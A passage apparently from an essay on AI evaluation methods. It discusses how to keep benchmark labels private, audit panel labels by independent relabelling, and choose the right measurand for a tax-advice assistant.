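One compromise is to publish half of the labelled answers after scoring and leave the other half with an independent institute. Outsiders could then recalculate the gain to within about seven points, using 200 labelled answers per version and the judge's pass rates. The institute could check the rest. The developer would need new questions and labels for its next claim, but further training would require new labels anyway.

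The paper on item-level data describes contamination as manageable and proposes that repositories record how people have used each item and whether it has leaked. These records would help honest evaluators avoid contaminated items, but they would not stop a developer from secretly training on published answers, so the final score should be based on items that are still private.

### Paperwork can give false assurance

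A complete record can still describe a bad measurement. The tax advisers might all share an outdated understanding of a rule, or the developer might have left difficult questions out of the sample. The ten-point gain could then mean little to users, even if every entry in the table were accurate. Standard forms also encourage people to measure what is easy to record. NAAIMES similarly warns that automated grading can favour what a machine can readily score over what the evaluator wants to know.

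The best reply is to test the record. An outside adviser could relabel 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the panel's verdicts. If the panel had been wrong about 10% of all answers, an adviser who recognised such errors would find about five, and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Reading the transcripts also helps. In NFHA's housing evaluation, people who checked the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

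Such checks can expose wrong labels and broken software, but they can't show whether "acceptable to a tax adviser" was the right thing to measure. A user who needs to know whether the assistant saves people money would need a different measurand, perhaps how much tax those people paid, and a new traceability chain for it.
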